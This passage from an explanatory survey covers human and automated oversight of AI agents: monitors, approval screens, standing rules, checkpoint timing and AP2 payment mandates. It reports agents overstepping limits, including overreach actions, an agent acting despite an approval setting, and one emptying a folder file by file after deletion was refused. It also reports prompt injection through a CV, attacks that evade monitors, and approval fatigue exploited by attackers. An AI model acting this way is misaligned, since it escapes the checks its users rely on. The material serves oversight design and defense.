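A modest number of monitor errors could remove the ledger's possible advantage over the full log. If reviewers approved all 13 violations that the monitor missed or couldn't decide, and 24.2% of the others, they would approve about 32% of all violations, almost the same as people using the full log. This rough estimate is pessimistic, because the ledger is supposed to display missing evidence as a gap, and some reviewers would notice it.

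The monitor also needs a complete record from every tool. When the researchers withheld part of the record, it detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Detection also fell, to 60, under a set of attacks adapted to evade the monitor. Without the comparison with the user's rule, the monitor detected only 30 of the 80, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. So a general warning about sensitive data is a poor substitute for the user's own restriction.

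Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They ran two small language models as agents, each in 120 malicious runs. With blocking, the number of runs with unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 for the first agent and from 58 to 7 for the second. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs with blocking. The monitor let through roughly one in ten of the runs in which an agent proposed something unsafe, while the people using the ledger approved nearly one in four unsafe actions. The two tests used different cases, so they don't establish that the monitor is better than a reviewer, but they suggest that clear violations should be blocked automatically rather than left for a person to spot.

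The researchers propose sending the "unknown" cases to a person, along with a list of the missing evidence. Blocking all of these cases can stop legitimate runs. When part of the record was withheld, blocking them reduced the share of legitimate runs that the agent completed to 76.7%.

### Faster review and false confidence

No one has tested how people respond to a wrong statement on the ledger. The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser.

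Their first experiment showed that a long record can easily hide an important choice. Twelve employees of a large technology company used the agent for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed. Many participants found the record long and repetitive.

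In a second experiment, 12 people checked answers using three kinds of summary. They identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the process looked reasonable. Each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

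Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a screen around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the supporting text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new screen for four and the ordinary record for the other four.

| Result | Ordinary record | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people identified an error | 271 s | 230 s |
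| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new screen seems to have made people faster and more confident without helping them find more errors. Judging by the published figures, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. Accuracy rose slightly because people using the new screen accepted two correct answers that had been rejected with the ordinary record.

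The rise in confidence is uncertain because it comes from only 11 answers per screen. Its 95% confidence interval barely excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. The participants also worked for the same company and had used agents before. Still, the pattern is worrying because a reviewer who is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to check it again.

One possible cause is the green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had supposedly met. The researchers prepared these marks by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the screen still showed a check. The ledger avoids this particular error by relying on recorded events. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) argues that researchers need to know what an agent's summary contains before asking how people read it.

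Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence among programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, they gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden error. This code passed the automatic checks on the screen, but participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. In 43 of 71 tasks with a hidden error, participants submitted the code with the error still there. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

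The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they had fixed the hidden error than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so a forced delay wouldn't necessarily help.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task immediately before had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall improvement after a visible failure.

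### Warnings about a compromised agent

An attacker can also use an agent to deceive the person supervising it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to complete realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, participants had to choose the best job candidate, but a hidden instruction in a CV had changed the agent's ranking.

Each person saw one of three warnings. After the tasks, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing the attack.

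| Warning | Noticed something | Identified the attack correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder with every response | 20.0% | Not listed here |
| An alert that interrupts the task | 25.0% | 17.2% |

Overall, only 14.1% of participants noticed anything. The differences between the warnings are less reliable, because the paper gives two sets of group sizes. It describes balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results list 183, 60 and 60. The 14.1% figure fits only the second set.

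The interrupting alert worked best when people could easily check the agent's output. With a cover letter, it raised the share who noticed something from 6.3% to 40%. With travel options, where the agent had inflated one company's price, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. A reader can see that a letter is poor but has to look up a fare elsewhere to know that the price is false. An approval screen could show the price from the seller's records beside the agent's figure.

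Warnings can also have the opposite of their intended effect. People who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often reported trusting the agent more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues suggest that such users take a warning as evidence that the system is protecting them, even when they haven't checked what it warned them about.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people supervising an agent avoided manipulative website designs, such as trick questions, more often but became less aware of them. They focused on the path the agent had chosen and had less attention for the rest of the page. An approval screen that shows only the agent's choice could narrow attention in the same way, so the screen should also show any important alternative the agent rejected.

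None of this helps if the screen never appears. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking and offered no setting to change this, although the ordinary chat mode required approval for the same kind of access. Both products may have changed since. A user who has seen some approval prompts could easily assume the agent will always ask.

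## When to ask: per action, at checkpoints or by standing rule

An agent can ask for approval before every action, at a few checkpoints during a task, or only when a standing rule requires it. A standing rule is a decision the user makes in advance about a whole kind of action, such as spending money. It lets the user decide once instead of dozens of times, which seems likely to reduce approval fatigue. But in an experiment in August 2026, people who had set their own rules let an agent overreach more often than people who judged every action.

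### Three designs on one simulated day

Yan analysed the decisions of 113 US adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant that proposed 18 actions during a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were needed for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The screen described each action in plain language but didn't show whether it was needed or overreach.

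Each participant used one of three designs:

- With per-action approval (34 people), the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review (44 people), a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- With standing rules (35 people), the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

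| Result | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting the rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three designs allowed most of the necessary actions.

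Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the 13 seconds they saved compared with per-action approval could easily be due to chance. They would probably save more time over a longer period, because the user sets them only once.

In automated review, the model sent every overreach action to the participant, so the 53.9% is the share that people refused. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can block overreach by itself. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a classifier can block an action without asking anyone.

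### Why the rules blocked less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most decisions therefore came back to them as prompts. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total, and the rules handled them as follows:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Executed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
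| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

The user had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The software followed every rule, but an "ask" rule blocks an action only if the user says no.

That doesn't explain why these participants said yes so often. If they had approved 40.3% of the prompts, as people did with per-action approval, about 95 of the 245 actions would have gone ahead and the two designs would have protected users about equally well. Selection may explain part of the difference, since the strictest people probably chose "never" and so weren't shown some of the prompts. But 60% of all overreach went ahead, even counting the actions that "never" blocked. Fatigue during the session is an unlikely cause, because people with rules saw fewer prompts than people who judged every action.

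Yan doesn't identify the cause. People who have just told an assistant to ask first may take the prompt as a sign that their rule is protecting them, much as some participants in the study by Li and colleagues took a warning as reassurance. Participants reported feeling in control in all three designs, so that feeling didn't indicate how much overreach they had stopped.

Many participants also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later prompted participants about an overreach action they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

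Participants most clearly missed the benefit of a "never" rule in the private information category, where both actions were overreach and the rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, and 17 of the 23 who chose "ask" then let the assistant read their private messages. They couldn't have known in advance that there would be no good reason to allow this that day, and a strict rule can block necessary actions, as "never" did 11 times across the other categories.

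Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people with per-action approval allowed. They may have been glad of the help, and their approval authorised the call. Wanting the assistant to announce the trip publicly is harder to explain, but 15 of the 31 people whose rules prompted them about it said yes, compared with 7 of the 34 with per-action approval. People may have been more relaxed because no real messages or money were at stake.

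The three designs differed in who made the decision, when they made it and how many actions it covered, so the experiment can't show which of these features weakened protection. The four categories were also very broad, and people might choose "ask" less often if they could write more specific rules. Yan assigned the last recruits only to the standing-rules group, to bring its size closer to the others. Among the 94 participants recruited before that, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

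### Rules that decide something in advance

A narrower rule is easier to commit to. The travel company's customer might hesitate to choose "allow" or "never" for all refunds, but could readily allow refunds to the card that paid for the booking and forbid refunds to any other card. The system would then not need to ask about either kind of refund later.

Yan suggests that a system could propose such rules based on what the user approves. If someone repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, for example, the system could offer to allow those without asking and keep asking about new recipients. However, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the person may just have been tired of answering. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about the permissions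 they give to agents. The system should therefore propose a rule in a separate question that states exactly what the rule will cover.

Refusals are ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a folder may try to empty it one file at a time.

Software also has to determine which rule applies to each action. Yan built a program that uses a model to categorize each tool from its description. In a simulation, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Yan had checked the categories used in the experiment by hand, so these errors would add to the weaknesses found there. The program also categorizes a tool only by its description, not by what a particular call would do.

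### How often to check a long task

Many agents carry out a whole task and show the user only the finished result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, including planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, they usually followed the same cycle:

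1. Confirm: they compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated that step and the ones after it.

More frequent checks add to the time spent confirming but shorten diagnosis and redoing. Zhou and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula for the expected time still needed when the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*:

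T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T\*(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Diagnosis covers the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*, and redoing covers those from *m* to *j*. T\* is the shortest expected time from a verified step to the end of the task, given the best choice of later checks. Software can calculate it by starting at the last step and working backwards.

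The formula assumes that each step is clearly right or wrong, that an error spoils everything after it and that a user who checks will notice. None of these assumptions always holds. Users failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 runs they watched. Some of the missed errors involved a hotel that was slightly more expensive but better located, which isn't clearly wrong.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people, using simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and in the model each step had an 87.5% to 93% chance of being right. Every participant did each type of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with checks at the points calculated from the model.

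The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made tasks 4.5% slower when it came late.

The savings would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every task in the comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy rates in the model, about a third of runs would have no errors. Extra checks could only slow those runs down. The agent's work also took 78% of the total time. A user who does something else while waiting would gain less from a faster finish and might lose more from an interruption.

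### A worked example with ten steps

Suppose the travel company's assistant rearranges a trip in ten steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance of at least one error. The chance that an error has already occurred by a check after step five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

If step three is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the assistant has to redo steps three to ten. With a check after step five, it redoes only steps three to five before continuing. The check saves five steps wherever in the first half the error occurs. The chance of an error in that half is 0.23, so the check saves an average of 0.23 × 5, or about 1.1 steps. If each step takes ten seconds, the check is worthwhile if it takes less than about 11 seconds.

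The full formula also counts diagnosis and the chance that a repeated step fails again. For a simulated image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues assumed ten seconds to confirm a result, three to inspect a step and ten to redo one. With those times, and leaving out the time to write corrections, the ten-step task gives these results:

| Checks | Expected time added to the first run |
|---|---|
| After step 10 only | 52 s |
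| After steps 5 and 10 | 45 s |
| After steps 3, 6 and 10 | 50 s |

One extra check helps a little, but adding a second loses most of the gain. A more accurate assistant needs fewer checks. If each step were right 99% of the time, the check after step five would find an error in only 5% of runs. It would save about 2.5 seconds of redoing work on average, but the check itself takes ten seconds. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a 16-step task. Their model placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or below, and only one, at the end, when accuracy was 99%.

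These calculations account only for time. If the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket in step four, redoing the step won't get the money back, and a check after step five comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In this example, the check should come before step four.

### When a question is worth asking

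A simple rule covers both time and money: ask when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove an equivalent rule for an agent that knows its own accuracy. It should ask a person when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose answering a question takes an amount of the customer's time worth $1. The threshold then depends on what an error would cost:

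| Action | Cost of an error | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights again | $0.50 | Never worth asking |
| Reserve the wrong seat | $10 | 10% |
| Cancel the wrong $240 flight | $240 | 0.4% |

An assistant that is right 99% of the time should reserve a seat without asking but ask before it cancels a flight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has similarly recommended to the US government that agents send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

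The chance of error is hard to know because models' estimates of their own accuracy are often wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models decide questions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then choose whether to act or ask a person. How often the models asked implied that they were overconfident in 66% of 304 comparisons. If an assistant estimates its accuracy at 99.9% but is right only 97% of the time, it will cancel flights that it should have asked about.

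Models also differ in how cautious they are. When the researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini asked about half the time when the accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano asked that often even at 91%. Training can correct this. One small model trained to calculate the expected cost made the right choice almost every time, but only when the prompt told it the accuracy. Otherwise it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. Stronger models may do better, but a developer can avoid relying on self-assessment by estimating the error rate from the agent's past work.

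Asking the user is pointless if no answer would change the outcome. The method in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the expected benefit of an answer with the mental effort of giving it. In tests that included flight booking and online shopping, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds.

Asking delays more work when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine two discounts. Answering either question delays the answer to the other, so a rule that considers each agent separately can't always make the best choice. An agent may also do better to ask while it still has other work to do than to wait until it is stuck. In simulations,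 a method that took these delays into account reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. But Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly.

### When people approve without reading

The simple rule gives a question credit for preventing the whole cost of an error, which is right only if the person catches it. If people catch only some errors, the agent should ask when:

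chance of error × cost of error × share of errors caught > cost of asking

If customers catch every error, asking them to confirm the $240 flight is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.4%. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, the threshold would rise to about 3%. If they approved everything without reading, asking would never be worthwhile, because each question would still cost $1 and no errors would be caught.

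A careless check in the middle of a task can even make an error harder to find. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, every step before an approved checkpoint is assumed to be correct. If the user approves the first five steps without noticing an error in step three, and the final result looks odd, the search for the error will start at step six.

The share of errors people catch can also depend on how often they are asked. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for a certain number of prompts and then gets steadily worse. Asking about every action let more dangerous actions through than asking only about those that seemed riskier, because the harmless prompts used up the reviewer's attention. This follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, and no one has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers. It also suggests that an attacker could hide a malicious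 request among many harmless ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

When errors are serious and people tend to miss them, a developer can block the action outright, have software check it against reliable records or use an automated reviewer that can reject it. Asking more often is the wrong response. An "ask" rule is less cautious than its place between "allow" and "never" suggests, since Yan's participants approved two thirds of the overreach that their "ask" rules sent back to them. If the travel company never has a good reason to refund a stranger's card, its software should block such refunds without showing anyone a prompt.

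## Purchases: confirming an exact order

A rule can block every refund to a stranger's card because such refunds are always wrong, but few purchases can be judged so simply. Whether an order for a machine is right depends on the model, quantity, price and delivery address, so the buyer has to confirm those details, and the software then has to place exactly that order. Laws written around 2000 address confirmation by encouraging sellers to give buyers a chance to correct mistakes. Payment companies are now working on ensuring that the software places the order the buyer confirmed.

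### A chance to correct the order

Suppose a workshop manager wants one packaging machine from a supplier's website but types 11 and presses "Order". A salesperson might ask whether she meant 11, but an automated shop may ship all of them before anyone notices. The United Nations (2007) gives this risk as the reason for Article 14 of its 2005 convention on electronic contracts.

Article 11(2) of the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) also deals with input errors, as does section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that US states enact individually. The Arizona Legislature enacted its version of section 10 as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*.

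| | EU directive, Article 11(2) | UETA, section 10 | UN convention, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller should offer | Effective and accessible means to find and correct input errors before ordering | An opportunity to prevent or correct the error | An opportunity to correct the error |
| Whom the rule protects | Online customers, though businesses can agree to do without it | An individual dealing with another party's automated system | A person dealing with another party's automated system, or the business that person acts for, in cross-border trade; consumer purchases are excluded |
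| What follows if the opportunity is missing | National law decides | The buyer can escape the order after promptly reporting the error and returning the goods as instructed, if she hasn't benefited from them | The buyer can withdraw the mistaken part after reporting it as soon as possible, if she hasn't benefited from the goods |

The EU rule imposes a duty on the seller, while the other two give the buyer a remedy. According to the United Nations' explanatory note to the convention, some countries with such a duty fine sellers who ignore it. Others let the customer cancel the contract or give consumers more time to cancel.

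The UN convention lets the manager withdraw the quantity but not correct the order, so she can't insist on one machine at the same price. An order with no quantity is usually too vague to be a contract, so the rest of the order would probably have no legal effect either.

A seller can avoid both the UETA and UN remedies by adding a confirmation screen that lists everything the buyer entered, even if the buyer doesn't read it. This shifts much of the risk to the buyer, who then has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. In some countries, she would have to prove that the seller knew or should have known about the error, which the UN note describes as almost impossible when only a machine handled the order.

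### When the buyer's own agent gets it wrong

These rules assume that a person is using the seller's website. If the manager asks her own AI agent to buy the machine, the order for 11 could come about in ways that the rules don't clearly cover:

- She types 11 in her message to the agent. The mistake is hers, but she made it while dealing with her own software, and the UETA and UN remedies cover mistakes made while dealing with the other party's.
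- She types 1 and the agent orders 11. No person made an input error. The UN rule excludes errors made by machines, and the UETA remedy covers only errors made by individuals.
- The seller shows a confirmation page and the agent accepts it without telling her. The seller offered a chance to correct the order, but only the agent saw it.

The manager probably can't escape the contract just because she never saw it. Under UETA, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, describes the legal basis for electronic transactions as well established even though AI agents are new, and notes that every state except New York has adopted UETA.

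It is less clear who should pay for the mistake. The UN note says that errors by an automated system should generally be the responsibility of whoever the system acts for. But it allows for exceptions, such as when that party couldn't reasonably have anticipated the error, and lists control over the software as a relevant factor. A company that programs its own ordering system has a lot of control over it, but someone who uses a technology company's shopping agent has very little, which may be a reason to hold the developer responsible instead.

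Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* raises the question of whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the card issuer is accountable for an incorrect purchase. The protocol provides evidence for resolving such disputes but doesn't assign liability.

### What the buyer signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a buyer has authorised in a form that sellers and payment companies can check. Its documentation assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. All checks have to run in ordinary code, even when a company uses a language model to communicate.

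AP2 relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. A signer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the data and whether it has changed since.

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, each purchase needs two signed records, called mandates:

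- The **Checkout Mandate** covers what the user is buying. It contains the order, which the seller has already signed, and a hash of that order.
- The **Payment Mandate** covers the money. It names the payee, the amount and the card or other payment method, and contains the same hash, so nobody can use it to pay for a different order.

The user approves both on a "trusted surface", such as a digital wallet, a browser or a separate part of the agent's app. No language model may control this surface. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* points out that an approval proves nothing if an agent can click its own approve button.

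Several parties then check the mandates:

| Party | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Seller | The Checkout Mandate has a valid signature, and its hash matches the latest version of the order |
| Credential provider (such as a digital wallet), and the card network if it takes part | The Payment Mandate has a valid signature, before they release a payment token |
| Seller's payment processor | The payment token is for this order |

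The seller and the payment processor each return a signed receipt that accepts or rejects the transaction.

AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign the mandates for the user, with a key the company holds, after getting the user's approval. The signature then shows only that the company claims the user approved, so everyone else has to trust the company's approval screen and its protection of the key. One company may also play several or all of the roles in AP2. If it runs the agent, the approval screen and the wallet, the wallet's check adds little independent protection.

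### Buying while the user is away

If the user is present, they see and approve the finished order. If they are absent, they approve limits in advance, which works like a standing rule for one shopping task:

1. The agent tells the user what it thinks they want to buy.
2. The trusted surface shows the limits, and the user signs "open" mandates containing them. These also include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
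3. The agent later finds an order that seems suitable and signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key.
4. The seller and payment companies receive the open mandates along with the closed ones, and check that the order and payment fall within the limits.

The limits can specify the sellers, products, quantities, payment methods, dates and maximum amount for one payment. For repeated purchases, they can set a total budget and how often the agent may buy. If a company's software doesn't recognise a limit, the company must treat the check as failed, and it can ask for the user to return and approve the exact order.

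The first version of AP2 covered only purchases with the user present, and support for purchases with the user absent is a recent addition. Older descriptions of AP2 also use different names for the records. In *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a guide from the payment company Worldline, a customer signs an "intent mandate" to buy a pair of sneakers on their release day for less than €250. In version 0.2, an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate would contain these limits.

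More than 60 companies backed AP2's launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, where two working groups are continuing work on the standard. According to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), Mastercard and Visa chaired the payments group as of May 2026, and availability in the EU will depend on payment providers and merchants. Support from large companies doesn't show how many purchases use AP2, and version 0.2 may change before the standard is finished.

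### Three machines instead of one

In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping destination. If the system has recorded only that the right person approved "the purchase", the agent could go ahead with the new order.

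Suppose the workshop manager approves one packaging machine for $12,000, and her agent then raises the quantity to three. With AP2, the two orders might look like this, with invented hashes:

| Field | Order she approved | Changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | PM-200 | PM-200 |
| Price each | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Quantity | 1 | 3 |
| Total | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| Delivery address | 14 Mill Road | 14 Mill Road |
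| Hash of the order | `7c1f…` | `e09a…` |

The manager has signed a Checkout Mandate containing `7c1f…` and a Payment Mandate for $12,000 with the same hash. When the agent asks for three machines, the supplier creates and signs a new order, whose hash is `e09a…`. The agent can't get this order through with the manager's approval:

- If it sends her original mandate, the supplier finds that `7c1f…` doesn't match the new order and rejects it.
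- If it replaces the hash in her mandate with `e09a…`, her signature no longer matches the contents. The agent can't produce a new signature because it doesn't have her key.
- If it signs a new mandate with its own key, the supplier has no reason to accept it, because the manager never signed an open mandate giving that key any authority.

The payment would also fail because the manager authorised $12,000 for the order with the first hash. To buy three machines, the agent has to show her the new order and get another approval.

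This works only if the supplier runs the check. If it had agreed to use AP2 but shipped three machines without comparing the hashes, another part of UETA's section 10 might help the manager. When both parties have agreed on a security procedure that detects errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can avoid the effects of an error the procedure would have caught. It is unclear whether a court would apply this rule to a change made by the manager's own agent.

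The hash protects only the fields in the order. The shopping system that AP2 works with determines what the order contains, and the sample order in AP2's documentation has no delivery address. If the supplier kept the address in a separate record, the agent could change it without affecting the hash, and the correct machine could be delivered to a thief. The limits for purchases made while the user is absent don't include a delivery address either, although developers can add new kinds of limit.

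A hash also treats every change the same way. If the supplier reduced the price by $50 or corrected the spelling of "Mill Road", the hash would change and the manager would have to approve the order again. Tsipursky suggests requiring a new approval only for material changes, such as a different supplier, destination or total value. This would reduce the number of prompts, but someone has to decide in advance which changes are harmless. A lower price is probably harmless, unless it comes with a later delivery date.

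### Why approvals should expire

An order can become wrong over time even if nothing in it changes. Suppose the manager approves the order for the machine at 10:00, but the supplier's website is down. At noon she buys the same machine from someone else. At 16:00 the website recovers, and her agent submits the original order. The fields, hash and signature are still valid, so without an expiry time she gets two machines. If the approval had expired at 10:05, the supplier would have rejected the order.

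Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example time limit for a narrowly defined action. An agent that has to wait for a price to fall needs much longer. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample open mandates in its documentation last an hour. The expiry field is optional, so a developer can create an approval with no expiry time.

The user may also want to cancel an approval before it expires. AP2's documentation says that the shopping agent should let users manage their active mandates, but cancellation then depends on software that the rest of the protocol treats as a potential attacker. An expiry time is more reliable because the seller and the payment companies can enforce it without the agent's help.

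An agent can still place a duplicate order before an approval expires. If the supplier saves the order at 10:01 but its reply gets lost, the agent may treat the order as failed and send it again at 10:02. Biometric Update's article recommends making each approval valid for one request. If the same request arrives again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

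Open mandates make duplicates harder to control because many different orders can fit the same limits. AP2 forbids the agent from submitting a second order under the same mandate unless it has received a rejection for the first. Payment companies may reject overlapping orders but aren't required to. If the agent's software breaks the rule and nobody else checks for it, permission to spend up to $15,000 on one machine could result in two purchases from different suppliers, each within the limit.

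### Mistakes that get signed

A signature preserves whatever the buyer approved, including any mistakes. If the agent misread the manager's request before preparing the order, it could show her three machines, and she could approve them and receive exactly three. Every check would pass because the order wouldn't have changed since she signed it.

Two programs can interpret the same unaltered number differently. AP2's documentation defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives that limit as 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents. The example for a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who assumed budgets were also in cents might write 100000 for $1,000, and a program that reads the number as dollars would allow the agent to spend $100,000. The trusted surface can reveal this mistake if it takes the amount from the signed record and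 displays it as "$100,000".

The manager also has to read the screen. Tsipursky discusses Oracle's plan to let companies require biometric verification by an authorised employee for sensitive agent actions. A face scan can show that the right employee was present, but not that they read the screen before approving.

Approving an order without reading it can hurt the buyer in a dispute. According to the documentation, valid mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw. If the manager later says that she wanted only one machine, the supplier can produce her signed order for three. She will probably also have lost the special right to withdraw, because she had a chance to correct the order on the trusted surface.

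Tsipursky recommends testing the whole process by having an agent present a convincing purchase request and then quietly change an important term. The company would then measure whether employees notice, whether the system cancels the original approval and whether the completed purchase matches what the employee approved. AP2's list of threats and countermeasures doesn't provide these results, because it describes how the checks are supposed to work, not how well a particular shop or wallet carries them out.

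### Permissions that are too broad

Advance permissions can let a bad purchase through even if everyone follows the protocol. Suppose the manager signs one of these permissions and then leaves, and her agent tries to buy three machines for $36,000:

| What she permits | Result |
|---|---|
| One PM-200 from this supplier, for up to $15,000 | Rejected, because both the quantity and the price are outside the limits |
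| Any purchase from this supplier, for up to $40,000 | Accepted |

The narrower permission still allows the agent to pay $15,000 for a machine that costs $12,000 elsewhere. According to the documentation, AP2's limits bound the worst possible outcome even if an attacker manipulates the agent's choice of product. But the buyer could still lose the full amount if an attacker persuades the agent to buy a worthless product that the permission allows. A spending limit should therefore be close to the expected price.

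Some of what a user wants is hard to express as a limit. In one example from AP2's documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard limits cover quantity and price but not distance from the stage. If the seller has already published specific seats or ticket types, the agent could list the ones near the stage as acceptable products. But if it lists every ticket for the concert, two seats in the back row for $1,000 would satisfy the permission.

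For an expensive or nonrefundable purchase, the user can let the agent search alone and then approve the finished order. AP2 also lets the seller require this approval if a request is too vague, such as one that names no specific product. The agent would then have to show the user the back-row seats before buying them.
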